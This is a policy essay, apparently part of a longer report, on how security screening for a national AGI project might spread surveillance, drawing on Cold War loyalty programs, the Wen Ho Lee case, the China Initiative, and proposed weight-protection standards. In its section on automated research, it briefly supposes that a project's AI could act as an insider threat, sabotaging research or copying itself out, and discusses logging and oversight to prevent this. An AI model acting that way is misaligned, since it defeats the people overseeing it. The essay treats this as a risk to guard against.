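In March 1948 British Prime Minister Clement Attlee introduced vetting, announcing that communists and fascists could no longer do work vital to the security of the state. An accused official could take the case to a panel of three advisers, but could not learn the sources of the evidence. The government tried to move people to less sensitive jobs instead of dismissing them. By the mid-1950s it had removed fewer than 200 officials from their posts, and many of them still worked for the government.

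After Fuchs confessed, Britain began investigating the backgrounds of people in its most sensitive jobs, including atomic ones, partly to reassure the United States, whose cooperation on atomic weapons it wanted. Atomic espionage therefore led to more intrusive screening in Britain, but mostly of people with access to important secrets, and the government didn't order a loyalty check of every postal worker.

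Storrs attributes the difference partly to Britain's more disciplined parties and stronger civil service. An American congressman could become famous by accusing a government department of hiding communists. A British member of Parliament had less freedom to act without his party and had no comparable investigating committee. Attlee's Labour Party was also strongly anticommunist, and the Conservatives had less to gain from calling it soft on communism.

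Some British vetting was secret, including checks on BBC staff by the security service MI5, so the public figures make Britain look more restrained than it was. Comparing two countries is also not enough to separate the effect of parties from that of culture or law. Still, the British case is strong evidence that a country can lose atomic secrets to spies without putting a large part of its workforce through loyalty tests.

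The precedent therefore gives little support to the claim that atomic secrecy caused the mass screening of the 1950s. Atomic secrecy was one justification among several, and it became more useful to politicians after the Soviet test. It also served as a model, clearly influencing oaths for students and scientists and perhaps the rules for federal employees. For an AGI project, this makes the fourth step of the argument less certain than it first appears. Strict security inside the project probably wouldn't spread far on its own, but it could spread quickly if a spy scandal gave politicians a reason to demand it elsewhere.

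### Limits from the courts, and what remained

Courts did little to stop the screening as it grew. Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee, lost her job because of unnamed informants she couldn't question. In 1950 an appeals court held that the president could remove anyone "of whose loyalty he is not completely convinced." The Supreme Court split evenly the next year, which left that ruling in place.

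By 1956 the political climate had changed. The Senate had condemned McCarthy, and newspapers and television were reporting on employees who had lost their jobs unfairly. That year, in Cole v. Young, the Supreme Court heard the case of Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector whom the government had dismissed for associating with alleged communists and attending meetings of a group on the attorney general's list. The Court held that the 1950 law allowed summary dismissal only from jobs in which misconduct could affect national security. Nobody had decided that Cole's was such a job, so his dismissal was illegal.

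Cole v. Young restored ordinary protections to a large part of the civil service. But as Rackow points out, the Court didn't decide whether employees could be dismissed for their associations, and the ruling didn't help those in sensitive jobs. It wouldn't help a researcher at a national AGI project either, because nearly every technical job there would count as sensitive.

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and an executive at a private defense contractor. The government had cleared him several times but revoked his clearance in 1953, relying on reports from people he couldn't question. His company had to let him go, and he couldn't find other work in his field. In Greene v. McElroy (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized a procedure that kept the witnesses hidden.

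Storrs treats the decision as giving defendants a right to confront their accusers. Brown (1986), in *Loyalty-Security Programs*, reads it more narrowly and thinks it had little effect, because the Court left Congress and the president free to authorize hidden witnesses explicitly. Brown's reading is closer to what happened. In February 1960 Eisenhower issued new rules that gave contractors' employees a hearing but allowed exceptions to cross-examination. The Workers Defense League, a labor rights group, complained that an agency head could decide whether the accused could question a witness, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower’s New Security Order for Defense Workers*. The hearing was still an improvement for people like Greene, who could now see more of the case against them.

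The screening shrank over the next two decades. In United States v. Robel (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred every member of certain communist organizations from working in defense plants. *Loyalty-Security Programs* records that the last dismissal on loyalty grounds was in 1968. President Nixon abolished the attorney general's list in 1974, and by 1977 the Civil Service Commission had stopped asking applicants about subversive associations, even for sensitive jobs. Brown gives more credit for the decline to Congress and the executive branch than to the courts. He also notes that the Vietnam War didn't reverse it, even though the war was against communists.

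The government tested millions of people but largely stopped within about 25 years, which is evidence that screening can shrink as well as grow. The people it had accused recovered more slowly. Storrs writes that officials in the 1960s passed over talented candidates because old accusations would have made their appointments controversial, even when nobody doubted their loyalty.

Screening for access to secrets survived, and today's rules still require a clearance to be "clearly consistent" with national security. Eisenhower's order set a similar standard for every federal job. Screening in the atomic program has changed even less. The current law, published by GovInfo, still calls for an investigation of each person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before a contractor may give them access to atomic secrets.

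## How AGI security could reach people outside the project

The history of the 1950s suggests that mass loyalty tests depend on a scandal and politicians who want to use it. But AGI security could also affect outsiders in at least six less dramatic ways, several of which wouldn't need a new law.

### Relatives and contacts

An applicant for a clearance has to name her relatives and in-laws, references, former supervisors, close foreign contacts, and people who knew her at her old addresses. These people didn't apply for anything, and some don't know the government has their names.

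In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most background investigations, discovered that hackers had stolen its files. American officials have blamed China. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the thieves took the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or live-in partners. The thieves also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and notes from some investigators' interviews. The 21.5 million don't include the other relatives, friends and references whose names and addresses were in the files. OPM gave these people no free identity monitoring, because much of the information about them was already public.

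If a national AGI project had 5,000 staff and each named 15 people, its files would include up to 75,000 outsiders. The actual number would be lower because colleagues would name some of the same people, and some of the people named would already work for the project. The government would know much less about most of these outsiders than about the staff. If the ratio in the OPM breach held, it would have the Social Security numbers of only about 460 of them.

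The evidence for this route is very strong because every application names other people, but most of them will never notice any effect. The real danger is to relatives whom a foreign government can reach. If China stole the file of the engineer with parents in Shanghai, it would learn that she had access to AGI secrets and where to find her parents, which would make them easier to threaten.

### Suspicion by ancestry

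Suspicion can also fall on people because they resemble the expected spy. The two best-documented cases both involve scientists of Chinese descent.

#### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. In the 1990s, Energy Department officials came to believe that China had obtained secrets about the W88, an American warhead, and the FBI's investigation focused on Lee. The department fired him in March 1999. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence, but they didn't charge him with giving anything to China.

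Wen Ho Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, much of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time served and apologized to him, saying the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation," as ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports.

Lee had copied weapons codes onto unsecured tapes, a serious violation whatever his motive. The FBI's director defended the plea bargain as a way to learn what had happened to the tapes (Freeh, in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*). But investigators found the copying only after they had suspected him of unrelated spying for years. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who later reviewed the case for the Justice Department, wrote that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong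 crime" because Energy Department officials had mischaracterized what China had obtained. The FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2001) called his report a case study in how not to conduct such an investigation.

Officials disagreed about whether Lee's ancestry had made him a suspect. According to TIME, Robert Vrooman, a former head of security at Los Alamos, called it "a major factor" and said 13 white scientists had made the same trips to China and met the same people without being investigated. Vrooman had a motive to attack the case, since the energy secretary had just recommended punishing him for his part in it. Bellows concluded that racial bias did not influence the decision to focus on Lee (Gehrke, 2001, *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*).

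The effect on Lee's colleagues is also in dispute. *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reports that the Energy Department's inspector general found no bias at the department's laboratories, a year after a department commission collected many complaints of it. Both accounts could be partly right, because an auditor can check promotions and clearances far more easily than whether coworkers have become suspicious of someone.

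#### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. Its clearest success came in 2021, when a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation. The FBI caught him with the help of a GE engineer he had tried to recruit.

The cases against academics went much worse. In most of them, prosecutors accused researchers of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant forms, not of theft. By September 2021 the Justice Department had brought 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions under the Initiative and obtained four convictions, according to department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). The department never clearly defined which cases belonged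 to the Initiative, so other counts are higher.

Several of the prosecutions collapsed:

- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. A year later prosecutors dropped all the charges, telling the court that they could "no longer meet" their burden of proof, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022).
- The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his arrest in February 2020. It took him back after a judge threw out the charges. MIT, by contrast, paid for Chen's defense, as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) notes.
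- Prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas. He pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI.
- A judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of fraud in September 2022, as Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, reports. An appeals court overturned his one remaining conviction, for a false statement, in 2024.

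Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen, who ended the Initiative, maintained in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022) that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. He didn't say the Initiative had been biased, but he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised closer supervision and more use of civil penalties for grant cases.

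The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran its own investigations of foreign ties at the same time, and these affected many more people than the prosecutions did. By July 2021 they had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, tried to measure the harm to scientists nobody had accused. They compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China to about 78,000 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of medical papers fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap first appeared in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain all of it. Among scientists with Chinese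 collaborators, those of Asian descent were affected more.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used a program that guesses researchers' ethnicity from their names. They found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive after 2016 and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start an American doctorate. The effects extended to researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of them probably born in America, and to people with no professional ties to China. They attribute the pattern mainly to perceived hostility, because few of these people had reason to expect prosecution.

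Surveys fit this explanation. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 percent didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, most often because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Xie and colleagues warn that their sample wasn't random and probably exaggerates the fear. Another survey, reported by Inside Higher Ed, is more informative because it also questioned other scientists. In it, 50.7 percent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 11.7 percent of the rest.

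Some of those who left worked on AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision center at UCLA, returned to China and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues mention a widely shared Chinese article that thanked Donald Trump for sending back scientists like Zhu. But China was also offering large budgets and prestigious jobs, and return migration was already rising before 2018. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) still describes both causes.

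A supporter of strict security could answer that the Initiative also hurt Chinese research. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* that it lowered the average quality of papers by researchers in China who had worked with Americans. Whether this was a good trade depends on which country lost more, and none of these studies settles that.

Of the six routes, this one has the strongest evidence of harm to outsiders. It also applies readily to AI, because a large share of AI researchers come from China and most of them do no secret work. A spy scandal at the project could make life harder for a Chinese American professor who had never applied to work there.

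### Suppliers

A national AGI project would depend on chip makers, construction firms, data center operators and perhaps cloud companies. Their employees could steal secrets or plant spying devices, so the project would have a reason to screen them too.

The best precedent for screening builders is the new American embassy in Moscow. Soviet workers made parts of it off site, and by 1985 the United States had discovered listening devices throughout the structure. It eventually rebuilt the top floors with cleared American workers and materials shipped from home. A government that feared Chinese devices in a data center might require electricians to have security clearances.

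Security measures at cloud companies have been milder. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by Americans with clearances who often lacked the skill to check their work. Within days, Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for that work. The change affected only people working on one customer's systems, and the company didn't need to investigate anyone's private life.

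The reports about Jensen Huang raise the possibility that scrutiny could extend beyond suppliers to their customers. Mint identifies the alleged Chinese asset as Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and her company as Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore. Nvidia says that such customers receive ordinary business information and no trade secrets. The reports are weak evidence that suppliers' employees will face screening, because they consist of an allegation about one executive and a demand for an investigation.

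Foreign suppliers also limit how far American screening can go. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and the United States can't run its clearance system in Taiwanese factories, so the project would have to inspect the chips or rely on Taiwan's own checks. Extending security screening to suppliers is well documented for people who build or maintain secret facilities, but much more speculative for the rest of the supply chain.

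### Control of knowledge

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, and the main duty to protect them falls on people who agreed to do so. But since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design atomic weapons or make their fuel has been secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. On the government's reading, this "born secret" rule covers a private citizen who works out a weapon design in a library.

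The government tested this reading in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

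No such rule exists for AI, and Congress would probably struggle to write one. Hardly any companies need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but a new training technique could improve a medical model or a search engine as easily as a weapon. Thousands of people might also discover the technique independently, many of them outside the United States.

Cryptography is a closer comparison because, like AGI, it has both military and everyday uses. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, won early court rulings that the source code he wanted to publish was protected speech. The government relaxed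 the export rules in 2000, and by then banks and online shops needed strong encryption. This is fairly good evidence that controls on useful knowledge weaken as its commercial value grows. But officials who expected AGI to decide a war might be less willing to relax controls than officials were with encryption.

Universities already have partial protection because export rules, including the deemed-export rule behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish. A laboratory loses this exemption if it accepts a contract that restricts publication or foreign staff.

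In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, of giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data from his work on an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for drones. He went to prison on a four-year sentence. Roth knew the research was military and the university had warned him, so we can infer little about ordinary academics from his case. But it shows how a secret program can impose its rules on a campus through a contract that a professor signs voluntarily. A national AGI project is much more likely to reach academics this way than through a ban on publishing AI research.

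### Identity checks on users

A company can lose some of the value of its model weights even if nobody steals them. A rival can collect large numbers of the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this. Spies and criminals can also use the models for hacking. Both risks give companies a reason to find out who their customers are.

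Some companies already verify their customers' identities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a person's government ID before using some of its advanced models through its developer service. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train powerful models.

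Banking shows how such checks can grow. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity, most of them about people who were never charged with a crime. An AI company with a similar duty might have to report customers for asking suspicious questions, and those questions would reveal far more about them than a bank transfer does.

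The June export letter gave companies another reason to collect such data, because a company that had verified everyone's nationality could have kept serving its American customers.

This route could affect more people than the other five combined, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. But its connection to a national AGI project is weak, because a secret project might have no public customers to check, and companies would want to stop distillation and hacking whether or not the project existed.

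### Reuse of cheap monitoring

Monitoring systems can also spread to people they weren't designed to cover. In 2024 DCSA began extending continuous vetting from people with clearances to federal workers in "public trust" jobs, who may handle tax records or other sensitive personal data but don't need access to classified information. It expected to enroll more than a million of them. So far, though, continuous vetting has stayed within the government and its contractors.

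AI could make this kind of growth much cheaper. Suppose a government wanted to read the messages of the 75,000 people in the earlier example. If an analyst paid $50 an hour spent one hour a week on each person's messages, the annual cost would be $195 million. If each person wrote and received 20,000 words a week, that would be about 27,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an AI model could read everything for about $105,000 a year. Analysts would still have to review whatever the model flagged, but the government could set it to flag very little.

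In March 2025, the press reported that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The visa program is good evidence that a government will use AI to monitor political opinion. It isn't evidence that a national AGI project would cause such monitoring, because the program had nothing to do with protecting AI secrets.

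A national AGI project would add to the risk of domestic surveillance if it gave officials a much better model for surveillance and left few outsiders who could refuse to let them use it. In part of their dispute in early 2026, Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. If the government controlled the project, it wouldn't have to negotiate over such a clause.

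### Four million clearances and no police state

About one in sixty American adults is cleared for classified information, and hardly any of the rest face the same vetting. If personnel security spread easily, much of the country should be subject to it by now. A 5,000-person AGI project would enlarge the cleared workforce by only about a tenth of one percent.

The polygraph strengthens the objection further, because Congress stopped its spread. By the 1980s, private employers were giving an estimated two million lie-detector tests a year, many to ordinary workers such as shop clerks. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned most of this testing but let the government, including intelligence agencies, keep testing its own staff.

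This is probably the best argument against the fourth step. It shows that a large security system can stay mostly within its limits for decades, though the two million tests show that practices can spread widely before Congress reacts.

It is less reassuring about AI. Much classified work involves weapons and intelligence, which have few civilian customers. AI companies sell to the public, hire heavily from abroad and share many of their methods with universities, so more people are close to the secrets. The size of the cleared workforce also doesn't show how many people could be affected because of their ancestry. Almost none of the scientists in the studies by Jia and Flynn and their colleagues needed a clearance to be affected.

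### The reforms of the 1970s

Congress has also restricted much of what J. Edgar Hoover's FBI did. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters.

The two most relevant laws are the Privacy Act of 1974 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Privacy Act limits how federal agencies share personal records, lets people see and correct many of their own records, and restricts the records agencies keep on how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires the government to get a special court's approval before it wiretaps someone in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The court can't treat an American as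 a foreign agent solely because of speech protected by the First Amendment. Someone in Oppenheimer's position today would have much better legal protection against ten years of wiretaps and leaked files.

Wen Ho Lee benefited from these reforms when he sued under the Privacy Act over leaks to the press. In 2006 the government agreed to pay $895,000, and five news organizations agreed to pay another $750,000. But the settlement came seven years after the leaks had ruined his reputation.

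The reforms also leave large gaps for most of the six routes. The Privacy Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student has no rights under it. It also doesn't regulate what a private AI company collects about its users or staff. Agencies can keep parts of clearance files secret to protect their sources. People with clearances have consented to much of their monitoring, but their relatives appear in the files without consenting. Agencies can also buy some data on Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

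Even where the rules clearly apply, agencies sometimes break them. According to a surveillance court opinion released in 2023, the FBI made roughly 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021 of a database of communications that the government had collected without individual warrants. Some searches targeted people arrested at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public learned of the searches because the 1978 law had created a court that reviewed them, though only after they had happened.

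A secret program like COINTELPRO would therefore be harder to run today and more likely to be exposed. The reforms protect much less against measures that the government adopts openly, such as export controls, or that companies adopt on their own.

### How much the project would add

Much of the surveillance described in this section would exist without a national AGI project, so only the extra intrusion counts against the project. American relations with China were bad before anyone in government planned for AGI, and AI companies are already hiring former intelligence officers to look for spies.

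In Flynn and colleagues' study of Chinese scientists, the effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, so the Initiative can't have caused all of them. Jia and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of one program, the NIH investigations. But the China Initiative started only months after those investigations and could have frightened the same people, so Jia and colleagues' 10 percent estimate is better read as the combined effect of federal scrutiny.

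The project would add the names of relatives and contacts to government files, and it would probably require security clearances for some builders and data center staff. Both effects are fairly easy to predict and would reach tens of thousands of people, most of them only lightly affected. Identity checks on users and cheap AI monitoring would mostly happen even without the project. For scientists of Chinese descent, the added harm could range from slight to severe, depending on whether officials excluded people by nationality and how they reacted to the first spy.

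The extra part could also be negative, because a project with written rules and appeals might treat foreign researchers better if the alternative is a series of improvised orders like the June letter. But the government would have to stop issuing such orders once it had the project, which it would have no obligation to do.

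## Ways to protect the secrets with less surveillance

A project would have less reason to check which of its staff are in debt if none of them could copy the model weights, but the people designing the strictest technical protections still expect to need vetting. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security engineers from AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach RAND's security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), relies heavily on hardware but also assigns every employee to one of five levels of vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with the same goal, and that program also includes personnel security.

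### Guarding the weights

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or sent between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Someone who controls the server can try to copy them at that moment. Under the draft standard, each AI chip would decrypt data only inside itself and encrypt the results before sending them out. This would stop an administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's powers, from reading the weights in the server's memory.

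Current chips don't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for their protection, and that chipmakers don't claim their chips stop physical attacks. An insider might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single one would release. Better chips will take years, because the manufacturer has to design the protection into the silicon.

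A limit on outgoing data is simpler. The draft would keep weights in sealed computer areas, each inside one building, and use hardware to cap the speed of outgoing data. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. This matters because monitoring may miss it: the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that methods from ordinary companies may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data center.

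A speed limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of weights for months does almost nothing to protect a training recipe, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also hinders research, because staff might have to send encrypted drives by courier between sites that share a training run.

Two-person approval guards against theft by one person acting alone. Two authorized people must agree to a sensitive action, such as moving weights, and the system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. If one in 1,000 staff is a spy and the project pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are spies is about one in a million. A foreign service that got two people into the same small team would have a much higher chance of getting them paired, so the draft suggests rotating the pairs. Thiergart and colleagues consider the measure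 especially important because companies can't vet people as well as a government can. It therefore replaces some vetting, but it also means that a colleague watches each employee during the most sensitive parts of the job.

The project can also reduce the number of people with direct access to the weights. The draft bans live programming in the sealed areas, so researchers would send in tested and approved code and get results back. They could experiment on a model without being able to copy it, but they would still need to know how the model works.

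### What a researcher remembers

No hardware can stop a researcher from remembering an idea and explaining it to someone else. Compartments limit how many ideas she learns, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two further measures that don't intrude on her private life. During a mandatory vacation, a colleague takes over her duties and may notice misuse. In a canary trap, the project gives people slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The trap works only if the project sees the leaked copy, and a spy can defeat it by paraphrasing. A false detail planted in a training recipe could also mislead an honest colleague.

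Thiergart (2025) gave the talk *Security* ten months before the draft standard. She said American clearances are too slow for AI companies, extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and the industry can't manage with only US citizens. She wanted the country to treat anyone who wished to work for it as an asset if they could pass some new form of vetting.

The draft proposes a "Private SF-86", a company's version of the government's security questionnaire, for staff at all five levels. Employees would have to report foreign contacts from the third level up, give notice of travel from the fourth level up, and accept restrictions after they leave if they are at the fifth. This would let many foreign researchers stay, but it still involves surveillance. The company could use only lawful private sources, so it would learn less than the government does, but the Privacy Act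 wouldn't apply to its files.

Technical controls can therefore replace a lot of personnel control over weights and very little over ideas.

### If AI does more of the research

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research. That automation could shrink the human staff. Suppose again that one in 1,000 employees is a spy. A project with 5,000 staff would have a 99 percent chance of employing at least one spy, while a project with 500 would have a 39 percent chance.

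If the project cut its staff from 5,000 people to 500, each remaining person would direct more of the work. If each could also reach ten times as many secrets as before, the expected loss would stay the same, because there would be a tenth as many spies and each could take ten times as much. A foreign intelligence service would also concentrate on those 500 people, so the share of spies among them would probably rise. The other 4,500 would no longer be closely vetted, but mostly because they had lost their jobs.

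Automation would help more if the AI's insights weren't shared with staff. An AI system doesn't socialize outside work, and the project can store its notes on guarded servers, much like weights. A human supervisor might need to know only that a new technique works, but someone who doesn't understand the research can't judge whether it is safe. Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI itself as a possible insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. The project would therefore need to log what the AI does, and logs of its conversations would also record what researchers say to it.

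*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a board set firm limits on what automated researchers may do, and that human oversight increase as these researchers speed up the work. The aim is to prevent loss of control, but good oversight would also mean that more people know the secrets. A project may have to choose between having fewer people to vet and having more people who could notice a dangerous mistake.

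### Limits on the security office

#### Fewer secrets, with expiry dates

A project with fewer secrets needs to vet fewer people. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel led by the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent if it classified less and for shorter periods. The panel suggested classification periods of one to five years as a general guideline.

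In 1972, President Nixon introduced automatic expiry dates for classification of six to ten years, with exemptions, and President Reagan dropped them in 1982. In 1995, President Clinton ordered automatic declassification after 25 years, and agencies released hundreds of millions of pages within a few years. Expiry dates can evidently work on a large scale, but 25 years is far too long for AI. An AGI project would need expiry dates measured in months, with a written reason for each extension.

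Congress can also put an expiry date on a surveillance power. It did so in 2001 for the power that the NSA later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An expiry date makes politicians reconsider a power, but they can keep renewing it, as Congress did repeatedly before letting this one lapse in 2020.

Security files could expire too, which would have helped Oppenheimer. But old records sometimes help catch spies. The FBI identified Klaus Fuchs partly through a paper he had written five years earlier. That paper was a record of his work, so a project could keep work records for decades and delete personal ones much sooner.

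#### Vetting by role

Khawam and Schnabel would match each check to the damage a person could do. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would base checks on the model's risk instead. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while staff on high-risk ones would need clearances and continuing security training. His criteria for high risk include autonomous decision-making and strategic planning. Leading models already do some of both, so his high-risk category could soon cover all frontier research.

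Vetting people by role has the best record of these safeguards. After Fuchs confessed, Britain limited its most intrusive checks mainly to people with important secrets, and the US Energy Department later cut its polygraph program by about nine-tenths. Both governments could still check the people who mattered most. But this approach limits surveillance only if people in the lower tiers are asked for less information, and the draft SL5 standard requires the long questionnaire even for the lowest tier.

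#### Reasons and appeals

Applicants who are denied a clearance can already get written reasons and appeal, but only within the executive branch. In 2019 Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins proposed a bill to ban the use of clearances for political retaliation and to create a government-wide appeals panel. The bill didn't pass, and its panel would still have been under the director of national intelligence, whom the president appoints.

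Canada has had a more independent system since 1984. A review body with access to secret files hears complaints about refused clearances. In one case it recommended that Robert Thomson get his clearance, but the official in charge still refused. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the recommendation wasn't binding. An AGI project would need a panel whose decisions bind the director, or at least one that can restore an employee's pay and seniority if the director won't restore access.

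#### Separate files

In 1973 a federal advisory committee on computer records proposed that people be able to stop the government from using their information for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The Privacy Act adopted part of this idea, but it lets agencies share records for any "routine use" they have announced, and they often share them with the police.

The security questionnaire makes a stronger promise that truthful answers about illegal drug use won't be used as evidence against applicants in a criminal case. Congress could extend this protection to the immigration status of relatives, whom applicants might otherwise hesitate to name. The project would still have to report signs of espionage to the FBI.

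Such a promise can fail under political pressure. Tax records have some of the strongest legal protection of any government files, yet in April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. A federal judge temporarily blocked the sharing that November. The project would protect relatives more reliably by never collecting their immigration status than by adopting any rule about sharing it.

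#### Outside audit

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding power over decisions such as training a new model, along with a specialized audit team inside the project. These bodies would examine the AI's risks, but Congress could also let them inspect the security office, including how many people it flags and how many it wrongly suspends.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows what an outside auditor can achieve. In 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone-records program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress, also under pressure from Edward Snowden's leaks, ended the bulk collection the next year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An auditor for an AGI project would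 need members a president can't easily dismiss.

#### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel through which technical staff could raise safety concerns. A representative would speak for the employee to keep her anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the dispute instead of just passing on the complaint. The State Department's experience supports requiring a resolution. Its Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, lets diplomats write to senior officials without going through their superiors. In July 2021 about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The warning reached Washington, but the evacuation in August was still chaotic.

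She would also widen the legal protection for whistleblowers. A 2013 law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, which is a difficult standard to meet for someone worried about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Her proposal would require only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Employees who report problems are least protected from retaliation when it takes the form of a suspended security clearance. In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the department had no proper process for employees to challenge a clearance suspension of more than a year as retaliation, although the law required one. A researcher with a legal right to complain can therefore still spend a year at home without pay. A short deadline for reviewing suspensions would probably protect her more than a broader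 definition of the dangers she may report.

### Accepting some leaks

A project could also put less effort into keeping ideas secret. The Seitz panel made a strong case for this in weapons science. It thought secret technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years and might stay secret for only one. Britain and China had built hydrogen bombs without a long delay, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. The panel also warned that secrecy harms a country's own research by limiting criticism.

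Secrecy lengthens the project's lead only if it delays the rival more than it delays the project. If the work would take three years in the open and secrecy makes it take 15 percent longer, the project loses a little over five months, and the rival must lose more than that for the lead to grow. Nobody has good figures for either delay in AI. For the Manhattan Project, rough estimates of the two delays were about equal.

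The project could guard the model weights closely but accept that some ideas will leak, and ask researchers for little more than ordinary confidentiality. This seems sensible for insights that a rival would soon find anyway, but it is riskier for the rare technique that would stay useful for years.

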